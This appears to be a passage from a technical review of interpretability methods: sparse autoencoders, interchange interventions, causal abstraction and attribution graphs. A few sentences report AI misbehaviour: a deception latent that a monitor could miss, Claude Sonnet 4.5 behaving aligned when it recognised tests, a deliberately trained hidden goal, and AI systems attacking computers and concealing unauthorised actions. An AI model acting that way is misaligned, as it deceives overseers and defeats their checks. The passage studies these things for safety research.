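Every method in the previous section returns candidate features, even when the activations have no parts. A readable label doesn't show that a candidate is part of the model. A latent that responds to spiders may correspond to a part of the model, but it may also exist because texts about spiders resemble each other, or because the method's training loss favours one description over others that fit equally well.

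Researchers can test whether latents belong to the network or to the method by changing either the network or the SAE and keeping the other fixed. If latents describe what a network has learned, they should vanish when the network has learned nothing, and they should stay the same when an arbitrary setting of the SAE changes, such as its starting weights or its size.

### Networks that have learned nothing

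In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied SAEs to transformers with random weights. These networks have learned nothing about language, so they have no learned features, but the usual automated scores did not distinguish them from trained networks.

Random layers scramble their input but rarely erase the differences between tokens. Every occurrence of "spider" enters the network as the same vector, and after several random matrices that vector is still different from the one for "bee". An SAE can therefore learn a latent for "spider" in a random network, and a language model will label it correctly, even though the network has learned nothing about spiders.

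The finding does not show that latents from trained networks are equally uninformative. A latent for sarcasm, like those Templeton and colleagues describe in Claude 3 Sonnet, depends on much more than the identity of one token. But an automated score measures whether the texts that activate a latent have something recognisable in common, so a latent for a single word scores very well. Scores therefore need a random baseline for comparison, as *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes for SAEs in general.

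### Different starting weights

An SAE's weights start at random values set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the seed. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on one MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. The same problem appeared in several layers of three language models, with two datasets and several kinds of SAE. TopK SAEs, which avoid shrinkage, depended on the seed more than the older ReLU SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, but that its features should not be treated as a complete list of those the model uses.

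The 30% figure counts every latent equally. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated for each latent how likely a similar one is to reappear in another training run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text, while the unstable ones contributed little individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

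Even the unstable latents can reflect real structure in the activations. On artificial data with known features, Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs could recover the right subspace but divide it differently with each seed. For example, suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle. One SAE covers the circle with four latents pointing up, down, left and right, and another has the same four turned by 45 degrees. By symmetry, both fit equally well. Each latent in one dictionary has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 to its nearest counterpart in the other, so comparing latents one by one would show little agreement, even though both dictionaries span the same plane.

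Seed instability is therefore a serious objection to treating each latent as a part of the network, but a weaker objection to claims about what groups of latents describe together. Stability across seeds does not prove that a feature belongs to the network, because all seeds share the same training loss, and a distortion caused by that loss will reappear in every run.

### Different dictionary sizes

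*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) varies the dictionary size to test whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that do not break down further.

They first moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, which they call stitching. Some of the latents could replace similar ones in the smaller SAE. Others improved its performance when they were added, so the smaller SAE must have lacked some of the information they captured, rather than only representing it more coarsely.

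Enlarging a dictionary in the hope of making it complete creates a different problem, because many of the larger dictionary's latents are not atomic. Leask and colleagues showed this by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first one's latents. Atomic latents should not break down into a few shared parts, but many of these did, often into combinations of latents from a smaller SAE. In Smith's example of coloured shapes, this would be like finding that the direction for "red triangle" is the sum of the directions for "red" and "triangle".

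Smith expected large dictionaries to converge on one fixed set of features if the strong hypothesis was true, but these results suggest that they don't. The results are weaker evidence about the network itself, because a sum of two directions can still be a unit of the computation. If a neuron in a later layer responds only when "red" and "triangle" are both strong, the model treats red triangles as a special case. The dictionary alone can't show whether this happens. Some splitting also comes from curved features, which an SAE must divide among many latents.

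### When a general latent fails to activate

Splitting would be harmless if a specific latent activated alongside the general one, so that a text about a red triangle activated both "red" and "red triangle". Sparsity discourages this, and *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) shows why.

Suppose a model represents "starts with s" as the direction (1, 0) and everything else about the word "short" as (0, 1), so that the activation for "short" is (1, 1). An SAE with a latent for each direction needs both latents at strength 1, so a sparsity penalty that sums their strengths is 2. If the "short" latent instead points along (0.71, 0.71), it can reconstruct the activation equally well on its own at strength 1.41, which reduces the penalty to 1.41. A penalty that counts active latents falls from 2 to 1.

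For this to work, the "starts with s" latent has to stay off for "short" but still respond to "snake". The encoder vector (1, −1) does this, giving a readout of 1 − 1 = 0 for "short" and 1 for "snake", which contains none of the "short" direction. The specific latent has now taken over part of the general one's function, which Chanin and colleagues call absorption.

A researcher who inspects the "starts with s" latent will find that it responds to "snake", "sand" and "silver", and will probably label it correctly. But it fails to respond to "short" for no visible reason. The failure comes entirely from the method, since the model still represents the first letter, and a probe along (1, 0) would read it at full strength. Training with a different seed would not fix this, because the failure lowers the training loss by the same amount in every run.

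The same thing could happen to a latent for deception, where it would matter more than it does for first letters. If some common form of deception had its own latent, the general latent might stay off in those cases, and a monitor that relied on it would miss them. Matryoshka SAEs, described in the previous section, are an attempt to reduce this risk.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

SAEs also leave part of each activation unexplained, up to 35% of the variance for Claude 3 Sonnet. The remainder could be noise, or it could contain rare features that a larger dictionary would find. It could also contain information that sparse dictionaries tend to lose at any size.

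Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give a mathematical reason to take this last possibility seriously. They imagine that an activation during reasoning has two parts. One is a cue that recurs in the same form, such as the word "wait". The other covers everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, such as the phrasing and the division into steps:

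h = a·v₁ + b·g

The cue has direction v₁ and strength a. The random vector g has an average squared length of 1 and is spread over k − 1 other directions, at right angles to each other and to v₁, and b scales it. Ma and colleagues assume a perfect dictionary with one latent per direction, so that only the sparsity penalty can cause errors. With a penalty of λ on total strength, the best solution moves every readout λ/2 closer to zero, or to zero if it was already closer than that.

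Suppose a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.4, so every readout loses 0.2. The cue survives with a strength of 0.8. If the varying part is spread over 4 directions, its typical readout in each is 0.5, and about half of its squared length survives. If it is spread over 100 directions, its typical readout is 0.1, and only about 1% of its squared length survives, even though the varying part as a whole is as large as the cue. Ma and colleagues prove that the surviving share shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows, and prove a similar result for TopK.

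Real SAEs differ from this idealised one, and nobody knows whether reasoning looks like a random vector spread over many directions. The researchers use this idealised model only to motivate an experiment.

### The search for reasoning latents

Several earlier studies looked for "reasoning features" by comparing text that contains reasoning with text that doesn't, and picking the latents whose activations differed most. But written reasoning also has a distinctive style, so this method would select a latent that responds to "wait" or "let's" even if it had nothing to do with reasoning.

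Ma and colleagues therefore set stricter conditions for a genuine reasoning latent. It must activate much more on reasoning than on other text, stay inactive on ordinary text that contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore", and still activate when the reasoning is reworded without changing its logic.

The researchers selected candidates in the usual way. They took 1,000 texts from each of two collections of written reasoning and 1,000 general web texts, and cut them into pieces of 64 tokens. They ranked latents by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and kept the top 100. They repeated this for 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning collection, using six open models from the Gemma and Llama families. In the main results, the candidates' average d ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, so they separated the two kinds of text.

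Next, the researchers looked up the words that activated each candidate most and inserted a few of them into ordinary web text. They tried several configurations, such as three single words, two pairs of words, or words with their usual context. This alone noticeably raised the activation of 45% to 90% of candidates, depending on the configuration.

That range includes effects as weak as d = 0.2. If only large effects count (d of at least 0.8), the share in the main results falls to between 23% and 66%. The researchers also classified each latent by its strongest result across all the ways of inserting words, which makes an effect easier to find. Results varied widely between configurations. At layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, with mathematical problems, 55 of the 100 candidates showed no notable effect, compared with 10 at the same layer of the smaller Gemma-3-4B.

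Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, then searched for counterexamples to the remaining candidates. It examined the texts that activated each latent and guessed what pattern the latent detects. It then wrote texts that fit the pattern but contained no reasoning, and reworded the reasoning that had activated the latent most. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it produced at least half of the latent's highest activation on the original reasoning. A reworded text counted if it produced less than 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind.

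Ma and colleagues ran this procedure on 248 latents and classified none as genuine. They classified 236 of them with high confidence as tracking something else. Many responded to phrases that open an explanation, such as "Let's break down", or to textbook phrases such as "We are given".

This is strong evidence against a common way of finding reasoning features. It is harder to judge how far it applies to SAEs in general. An adversary with ten attempts might also defeat latents whose meaning nobody disputes, and it would help to know how many of those survive the same test. Inserting "wait" is also an imperfect test, because a reader who sees "wait" in the middle of a recipe may reasonably expect the writer to reconsider something. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the information could be spread over many latents, or that one latent could mix a cue with some aspect of reasoning.

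The study also looked for a part that means "I am now reasoning", which a reasoning model may not need. A model could use features to reason from "spins webs" to "spider" to "8" without one.

A small steering test provided little further evidence. Ma and colleagues took the top three candidates at layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B and added each one's direction at twice its highest activation. None of them improved the model's score on competition mathematics problems or on GPQA, a set of hard four-choice science questions. The paper describes the changes as minimal or negative, but two of the three were large. One candidate lowered the GPQA score from 37.9% to 13.6%. Guessing would give about 25%, so the intervention probably disrupted the model's output altogether.

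### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

Someone who already knows which concept to look for can train an ordinary probe and skip the SAE. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), looks back on a Google DeepMind team's comparison of the two approaches. On texts unlike the training data, a probe built from a few SAE latents generally did not work better than a plain probe. The team had expected it to, which was reasonable because a plain probe can use any accidental pattern that separates the training examples, while a probe limited to a few meaningful latents has less opportunity to do so.

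SAEs did similarly poorly at making models unlearn things. They also failed to beat simple steering when Anthropic investigated Claude Sonnet 4.5. This model had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's safety tests, because it often recognised that it was being tested. Subtracting a steering vector for this awareness raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to about 8%. Nanda and colleagues note that researchers had worked hard on SAEs partly because they hoped to find cleaner directions for this sort of task.

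If latents were the model's own variables, classifiers built from them should carry over to new texts. In the artificial data of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, described earlier, reading features with the true directions did carry over to new combinations. The failure in real models is therefore some evidence that SAEs have not found the right directions, at least for the concepts tested. But the comparison also favours plain probes, because a probe trains on labelled examples of one concept, whereas an SAE has to divide its latents among everything that occurs in the text, without labels for the concept being tested.

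### The case for discovery

The best defence of SAEs is that they can find features researchers haven't thought to look for, which probes can't do. Nanda and colleagues, who are critical of SAEs in other respects, credit them with revealing that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing, and that some models plan ahead without stating the plan in their output. They also credit SAEs with helping researchers uncover a hidden goal that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

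In this role, a latent only has to suggest a hypothesis, even if it isn't a true part of the network. The researcher can then test the hypothesis without the SAE by collecting examples, training a probe and intervening. A misleading latent wastes some time, but these tests should expose it. They don't protect against missing latents, because if absorption hides a concept or the dictionary never contained it, nothing prompts the researcher to look for it. SAEs are therefore much better suited to showing that a model represents something than to showing that it doesn't.

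A more philosophical defence is that a network may have several correct decompositions. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, as someone might choose between a city map and a road atlas. The character counts support this view, since either ten latents or one curve can describe them. But some descriptions are still wrong. The absorbed "starts with s" latent, for example, is zero on "short" even though the model represents the s. A decomposition should be judged by what it predicts, including the effects of changing the activations.

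### Back to the neurons

Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, now thinks the field should not have needed such dictionaries. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons in the image network InceptionV1. He blames flaws in the network's design and weak tools for studying it. With later design improvements and the same size and training data, he finds 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. In his view, someone who studies an SAE is studying a second model instead of the network itself.

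His argument also applies to the textbook example in the first section, the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), he now thinks such a neuron detects pointed shapes. It also responds to pool tables, but not to a snail's shell. He reports that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. In 2023, he could interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons.

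Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis. If he is right, the units belong to the network, since nobody doubts that neurons do, but it would still be unclear whether their *meanings* do. The label "pointed shapes" is broad enough to fit many sets of pictures, so labels for neurons need the same comparison with random networks as labels for latents. A single main meaning also doesn't account for everything a neuron does. The Hindustan Times quotes Neel Nanda's worry that a neuron for pointed objects could serve an entirely different purpose when it is active together with another neuron.

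### How two laboratories changed course

Smith and the rest of the DeepMind team that ran the comparison with probes gave SAEs a lower priority in March 2025. In December 2025 the team announced a broader change, from trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Under this approach, researchers choose a problem that matters for safety, find a task on today's models that measures progress on it, and try the simplest methods first.

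The team's reasons are partly about evidence. Through much of 2024, it judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of latents. Nanda and colleagues now say they don't know how to interpret that measure. Perfect reconstruction would be wonderful but seems unrealistic, and nobody can say how small the error needs to be. The team learned more from tests on practical tasks. They still consider SAEs powerful for discovery, but the technique did not seem useful enough to them to justify the amount of work the field was putting into it. They can't rule out that more ambitious goals would succeed with more time.

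One commenter on the post objected that this way of choosing research would have ruled out many great scientific breakthroughs, since Newton could hardly have said in advance what his mechanics would be useful for. Nanda and colleagues accept that some researchers should keep working out of curiosity but disagree among themselves about how many.

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team's main goal had long been to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying models at other levels of abstraction.

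Lindsey's reasons include urgent practical needs. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the model at the time. Reading what a model writes may also become a less reliable way to catch problems, as a later section discusses. These needs would be just as urgent if full decomposition were possible but slow, so the change of priorities is weak evidence about whether networks have parts. The team was also still interested in SAEs at the time of the announcement. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* called them a valuable tool and presented a new variant, the turn-averaged SAE.

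## When a feature counts as part of the computation

A latent could survive every change of seed and dictionary size and still have nothing to do with the model's answer. Researchers make three different claims about a candidate feature, and each needs its own evidence:

- A probe can decode the feature from the activation.
- Changing the activation along the feature's direction can alter the output.
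- The model computes with the feature in the way the researcher describes.

A description that meets the last condition is mechanistically faithful, meaning that it matches the computation that produces the output.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a toy network that shows how the three claims differ. The network takes a number x, computes the hidden activation (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x.

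| Hidden number | Can a probe read x from it? | Can changing it alter the output? | Does it carry x to the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | Yes | No | No |
| h₂ | No | Yes | No |
| h₃ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A probe can recover x perfectly from h₁, but the output doesn't depend on h₁. Setting h₂ to 3 raises the output by 6, but h₂ is zero for every input, so the network never uses it. Steering a language model can likewise change its output through a feature that the model doesn't normally use.

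### Swapping one step of an algorithm

To test a hypothesis about how a model computes its output, a researcher has to write the hypothesis as an algorithm with named intermediate variables. Atticus Geiger and colleagues provide a framework for this in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each of its variables matches some part of the network's state, and changing a variable affects the algorithm's output in the same way that changing the matching part affects the network's output.

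The main test is the interchange intervention. The researcher runs the algorithm on one input, the base, but gives one variable the value it has on another input, the source. The researcher then runs the network on the base, replaces the matching part of its activations with the values from the source, and compares the network's output with the algorithm's.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a + b + c. It might compute either a + b or b + c first. Its ordinary outputs don't distinguish the two algorithms, because both give 6 for the base input (1, 2, 3) and 16 for the source input (4, 5, 7). Patching the activation that stores the intermediate sum from the source run into the base run does distinguish them. If that activation stores a + b, its source value is 9, and adding the base's c gives 9 + 3 = 12. If it stores b + c, its source value is 12, and adding the base's a gives 1 + 12 =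 13.

One pair of inputs is not enough, because an activation that stores a + c would also give 11 + 2 = 13. A second source, (4, 9, 7), separates these cases:

| What the patched activation stores | Output with source (4, 5, 7) | Output with source (4, 9, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 16 |
| b + c | 13 | 17 |
| a + c | 13 | 13 |
| a + b + c | 16 | 20 |
| Nothing the output depends on | 6 | 6 |

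Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the patched network gives the algorithm's answer. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), an accuracy of 100% means that the algorithm exactly abstracts the network, and a lower accuracy measures how closely it approximates the network. Even a result of 100% applies only to the interventions tested.

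### Learning which part to swap

Patching whole neurons cannot isolate a + b if the neurons that store it also store c. Distributed alignment search (DAS), another method from Geiger and colleagues, learns which subspace to patch. For a single direction v of length one, the patched activation is

x_patched = x_base + ((x_source − x_base) · v) v

The activation takes on the source's value along v and keeps the base's values in all directions at right angles to v. Training starts from a random v and adjusts it to make the patched network more likely to give the answer determined by the algorithm for each pair of inputs. The network's weights do not change. Variables that need several directions use a larger subspace.

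DAS can find structure that patching neurons would miss. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, cite a small network that takes two pairs of items and decides whether both pairs contain equal items or both contain unequal items. The network first computes whether the items in a pair are equal, as a person might, but it represents the result only in directions that span several neurons. Wu, Geiger and colleagues also report accuracies of around 85% for DAS on a simple reasoning task in the language model Alpaca, even on inputs unlike those used in training.

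### Success through a dormant pathway

Since DAS looks for any direction that produces the right output, it may find one that the network doesn't use. In the toy network, consider v = (0.71, 0.71, 0), which combines h₁ and h₂. With a base of x = 1 and a source of x = 5, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching along v gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched h₃. The patch picks up the difference between the inputs from h₁, which doesn't affect the output, and writes part of it into h₂, which is normally inactive.

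Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. The model has to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John then gives some milk to someone. The right continuation is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between these two groups of heads but contributes almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the signal both in this MLP and in the residual stream just after it. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. Values above 100% mean that the model on average preferred the wrong name after the patch, as intended.

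| Where they patched | Everything | Learned direction | Learned direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Copying the activation along one direction in the MLP removed almost half of the preference, although copying the whole activation removed none. Most of that effect vanished without the direction's disconnected part, whose values don't reach later layers. In the residual stream, the direction's effect hardly depended on its disconnected part.

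Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common. The MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its neuron space are disconnected. They also show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple edit of the model's weights. An edit that makes the model say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome might therefore work in a layer that doesn't store the tower's location. This would explain an earlier finding that such edits succeed whether or not the edited layer stores the fact.

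Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" because even h₃, the genuine pathway in the toy network, fails the test of removing a direction's disconnected part. Lowering h₂ by 1 while raising h₃ by 2 leaves the output unchanged, so the h₃ direction overlaps with a disconnected one. Removing that overlap leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this direction moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. In their view, the toy network copies its input in more than one way. Makelov and colleagues concede in a footnote that the labels are artificial in this example, because rotating the hidden layer would make the "illusory" direction the genuine one. In a real model, they say, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's neurons with the residual stream.

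The two groups also disagree about whether DAS found anything in the MLP. The learned direction made GPT-2 choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components often share a signal, so a component that accounts for half of a preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer on its own.

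Wu and colleagues show that removing the disconnected part is an unreliable test, but their reply doesn't explain the −8% result. If the MLP normally passed the signal on, copying its whole activation should have passed it on too.

### Comparing a part with the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) turn this comparison into a general check. Patching the whole activation at a site involves no training, so its effect shows what the network passes on there. They prove that for small changes, the effects of patching orthogonal parts add up to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts change the output in the opposite direction.

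For example, suppose the source activation differs from the base by (1, 0), but the output depends only on the second number. Patching the whole activation leaves the output unchanged. Patching only along the learned direction (0.71, 0.71) adds (0.5, 0.5) and raises the output by 0.5, while the rest of the difference, (0.5, −0.5), would lower it by 0.5. The learned direction has an effect because it leaves out the part of the difference that would cancel it, not because it isolates the concept more cleanly than the whole activation does.

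Across six small language models, DAS with its usual training objective had a larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. That objective keeps rewarding larger effects. At the last activation before the output, patching the whole activation has exactly the same effect as switching the entire input, but the median effect of DAS across tasks was 1.64 to 3 times as large, depending on the model. When trained from the same starting directions to match the effect of switching the input, DAS typically came within 3% of it.

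By this standard, the score for the learned direction in GPT-2's residual stream is also somewhat inflated, since patching the direction scored 140.7% and patching the whole activation scored 123.6%. But patching the whole activation also worked, so the site does carry the signal.

### What a latent does

SAE latents don't have this problem, because SAE training doesn't reward effects on the output. But a label based on the texts that activate a latent describes when it is active, not what it does. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) try to work out a latent's function from the weights alone.

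We can treat a latent as a pair of vectors: an encoder vector that reads from the residual stream and a decoder vector that writes to it. Comparing the encoder vector with each token's embedding shows which input tokens would activate the latent. Multiplying the decoder vector by the unembedding matrix shows which output tokens the latent makes more likely, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". Multiplying it by the next attention layer's matrices shows whether the latent changes where a position attends or how much attention it receives. A latent that affects attention may be important to the computation even if it doesn't relate to any recognisable word.

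In two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of latents promoted a coherent group of tokens. This share depends on cut-offs that Liu and Deng chose, but the pattern across layers was stable when they varied the cut-offs. In Llama 3.1 8B, latents in early layers mostly recognised input tokens and those in late layers mostly predicted output tokens.

To test the predictions, the researchers set individual latents to zero on the text that activated each one most. Zeroing a latent that the weights linked to a token changed that token's score by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model. For similar latents without such a link, the median change was 0.02 to 0.13. Latents predicted to steer attention also affected it far more than similar latents did.

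Unlike a label alone, this is evidence that altering a latent changes the output predictably. It is weaker evidence that the model computes with the latent. Subtracting *any* vector that points towards "freezer" in the unembedding tends to lower the score of "freezer", especially in late layers, whether or not the model treats that vector as a unit. The method also follows a latent only to the next attention layer or directly to the output, while attribution graphs, covered in the next section, connect latents across many layers.

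### When the map does the work

DAS assumes that each variable occupies a flat subspace. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and some features are not stored that way, so it seems natural to allow more flexible maps between activations and variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any limit on the map, the test becomes empty. *Any* algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves the task, provided that:

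- there are no more possible inputs than whole numbers, which is true of text;
- no layer loses information about the input;
- every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

This is roughly because an activation that preserves the whole input also determines every variable that can be computed from it. A complicated enough map can compute a + b, swap in a different value, and then pick an activation that makes the network output 12. Another map can do the same for b + c and 13. Both algorithms pass because the maps themselves compute the sums.

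Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned. They tested Pythia language models on the task with the two names, using an algorithm whose one variable records the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, accuracy reached 100% even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. This resembles the finding that SAEs produce interpretable latents in random transformers.

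Testing a learned map on new inputs offers some protection, since the theorem guarantees only that a map exists, not that it works on inputs outside its training data. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on names that had not occurred in training, the maps failed. The maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, so the held-out inputs have to differ from the training data in a relevant way.

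### Several explanations for one behaviour

Restricting the map does not guarantee a unique answer either. Suppose the adding network stores b, s = a + b and t = b + c, and outputs s + t − b. With the original source, patching s gives 9 + 5 − 2 = 12, and patching t gives 3 + 12 − 2 = 13. Both algorithms from the earlier example score 100% across all pairs of inputs, and each patch changes only one stored number. Neither algorithm includes the network's step of combining both sums and subtracting b.

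Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found the same kind of ambiguity in trained networks. They trained tiny networks, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. These networks are small enough to check every candidate explanation. Many different subnetworks (circuits) reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and a given circuit had several valid interpretations. They also started with two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for each in the network. Both algorithms matched perfectly under interchange interventions, each in several parts of the network.

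XOR has only four possible inputs, so few interventions could tell explanations apart. Larger tasks allow more tests, but larger networks also have many more candidate circuits, and nobody can check them all.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether explanations need to be unique. A researcher who only wants to predict or control a model can use any explanation that does so reliably. Some of the ambiguity may also be real redundancy, as in the network that stores both sums. But an overseer who wants to know which considerations led to an answer needs more than a circuit that could have produced it, because another circuit may also have contributed.

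### Is the case for linear features circular?

The choice of map has to be limited, and researchers usually allow only linear maps. The architecture partly supports this restriction, because later layers begin by taking dot products. Linear maps are also simple. They can rotate an activation and select part of it, but they can't carry out many steps of computation, so when one succeeds, it is more likely that the network did the work.

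Critics could call this circular, because researchers accept only linear maps on the belief that features are linear, and then cite the success of those maps as evidence for that belief. Sutter and colleagues raise this worry themselves, asking what a method can show about a hypothesis it relies on.

For a single variable, the argument is not circular, because a linear map can fail, so finding one that works is informative. As a Pythia model with 410 million parameters learned the task with the names, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model's own performance did, whereas a large non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues say this result draws them to the linear hypothesis, but they cannot justify the preference formally. They also note that linear maps sometimes score higher than the model itself, so even linear maps may learn part of the task.

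The argument becomes circular if researchers treat every failure of a linear map as proof that the variable is absent. In the small network that compares pairs, linear maps worked much less well in the third layer, while non-linear ones worked almost perfectly in every layer. The drop in the linear result suggests that the variable is gone by the third layer, but the onion representations described earlier show that a variable can still be there when linear swaps fail. The non-linear result suggests that it is still there in another form, though the non-linear map might have recomputed it. Linear maps can therefore support the weak hypothesis one variable at a time, but they cannot establish the strong one.

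## Tracing the steps of a computation from feature to feature

An interchange intervention tests an algorithm that someone has already proposed, and for a long computation, guessing the steps may be the hardest part. Two Anthropic papers from March 2025 use attribution graphs to find candidate steps without guessing. An attribution graph maps how the latents active on one prompt affect each other and the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to build these graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku.

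### How to build an attribution graph

An SAE describes the activations at one layer, but it doesn't explain how one layer's latents lead to the next layer's, because the MLPs in between are nonlinear. A transcoder replaces an MLP instead. It reads the MLP's input and predicts its output using a few active latents. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents each read from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

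m̂ᵢ = D₁ᵢz₁ + D₂ᵢz₂ + … + Dᵢᵢzᵢ

Here m̂ᵢ approximates mᵢ, the vector that the MLP in layer i adds to the residual stream. The list zⱼ gives the strengths of the latents in layer j, and the matrix Dⱼᵢ holds the directions they write into layer i. Models often amplify the same concept over several consecutive layers, and a single cross-layer latent can represent the whole series.

The researchers then choose a prompt and freeze the attention patterns by recording how much each position attends to every other position and keeping those amounts fixed. Otherwise, changing one latent could change where the model attends, and the latent's effect on other latents would no longer be proportional to its strength.

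The transcoder's predictions are imperfect, so at each layer and position the researchers add an error term equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the predicted one. The altered model then gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

With attention frozen and the MLPs replaced, the direct effect of one latent on another is its strength times a fixed weight. A latent's readout is the sum of all the effects on it. As an invented example, suppose four things affect a latent that makes the model say "Austin":

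| Source | Strength | Weight | Effect on "say Austin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| "Say a capital" | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| "Dallas" | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Error term | | | 0.3 |

The readout is 3.4, and "Dallas" directly supplies 12% of it. If "Dallas" also supplies 80% of the input to "Texas", which supplies 44% of the readout, then "Dallas" indirectly supplies another 0.8 × 0.44, or about 35%, for a total of about 47%.

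A full graph can have millions of such connections even for a short prompt, so the researchers keep only the nodes and connections that most influence the output. This typically removes 90% of the nodes but reduces the amount of behaviour explained by only 20%. The pruned graph may still have hundreds of nodes, so the researchers manually group latents with similar roles.

The graph describes the altered model, so it provides only hypotheses about the original. To test them, researchers change groups of latents in the original model and check whether later latents and the output respond as the graph predicts. They usually set a group to a negative multiple of its normal strength, because setting it to zero often has too little effect. They also keep attention frozen, which makes a direct connection between two latents almost certain to pass the test, so the informative results are the effects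 further along the path, especially on the output.

### From Dallas through Texas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it correctly completed with "Austin". As in the spider question, the intermediate answer, Texas, appears in neither the prompt nor the output.

In the graph, latents for "Dallas" activate latents for "Texas", and latents for "capital" activate "say a capital" latents. These two paths meet at latents for saying "Austin". Suppressing the "Dallas" group in the original model weakened the "Texas" group, left the "say a capital" group mostly unchanged, and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" group made it give answers that were not capitals.

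The researchers then took the "California" latents from a matching prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" in the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is the change we would expect from the meaning of the replacement, so it meets the test described for the spider example in the first section. Replacements that were not US states sometimes had to be activated more strongly to change the answer.

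The graph also contains a shortcut, in which some "Dallas" latents promote "Austin" without going through "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model reasons in two steps and uses the shortcut at the same time. The swap shows that the state can determine the answer, but not how much of the original answer came from the two-step path. A strong enough push towards California could override a shortcut that normally matters. So the model did infer Texas, but that may be only part of why it answered "Austin".

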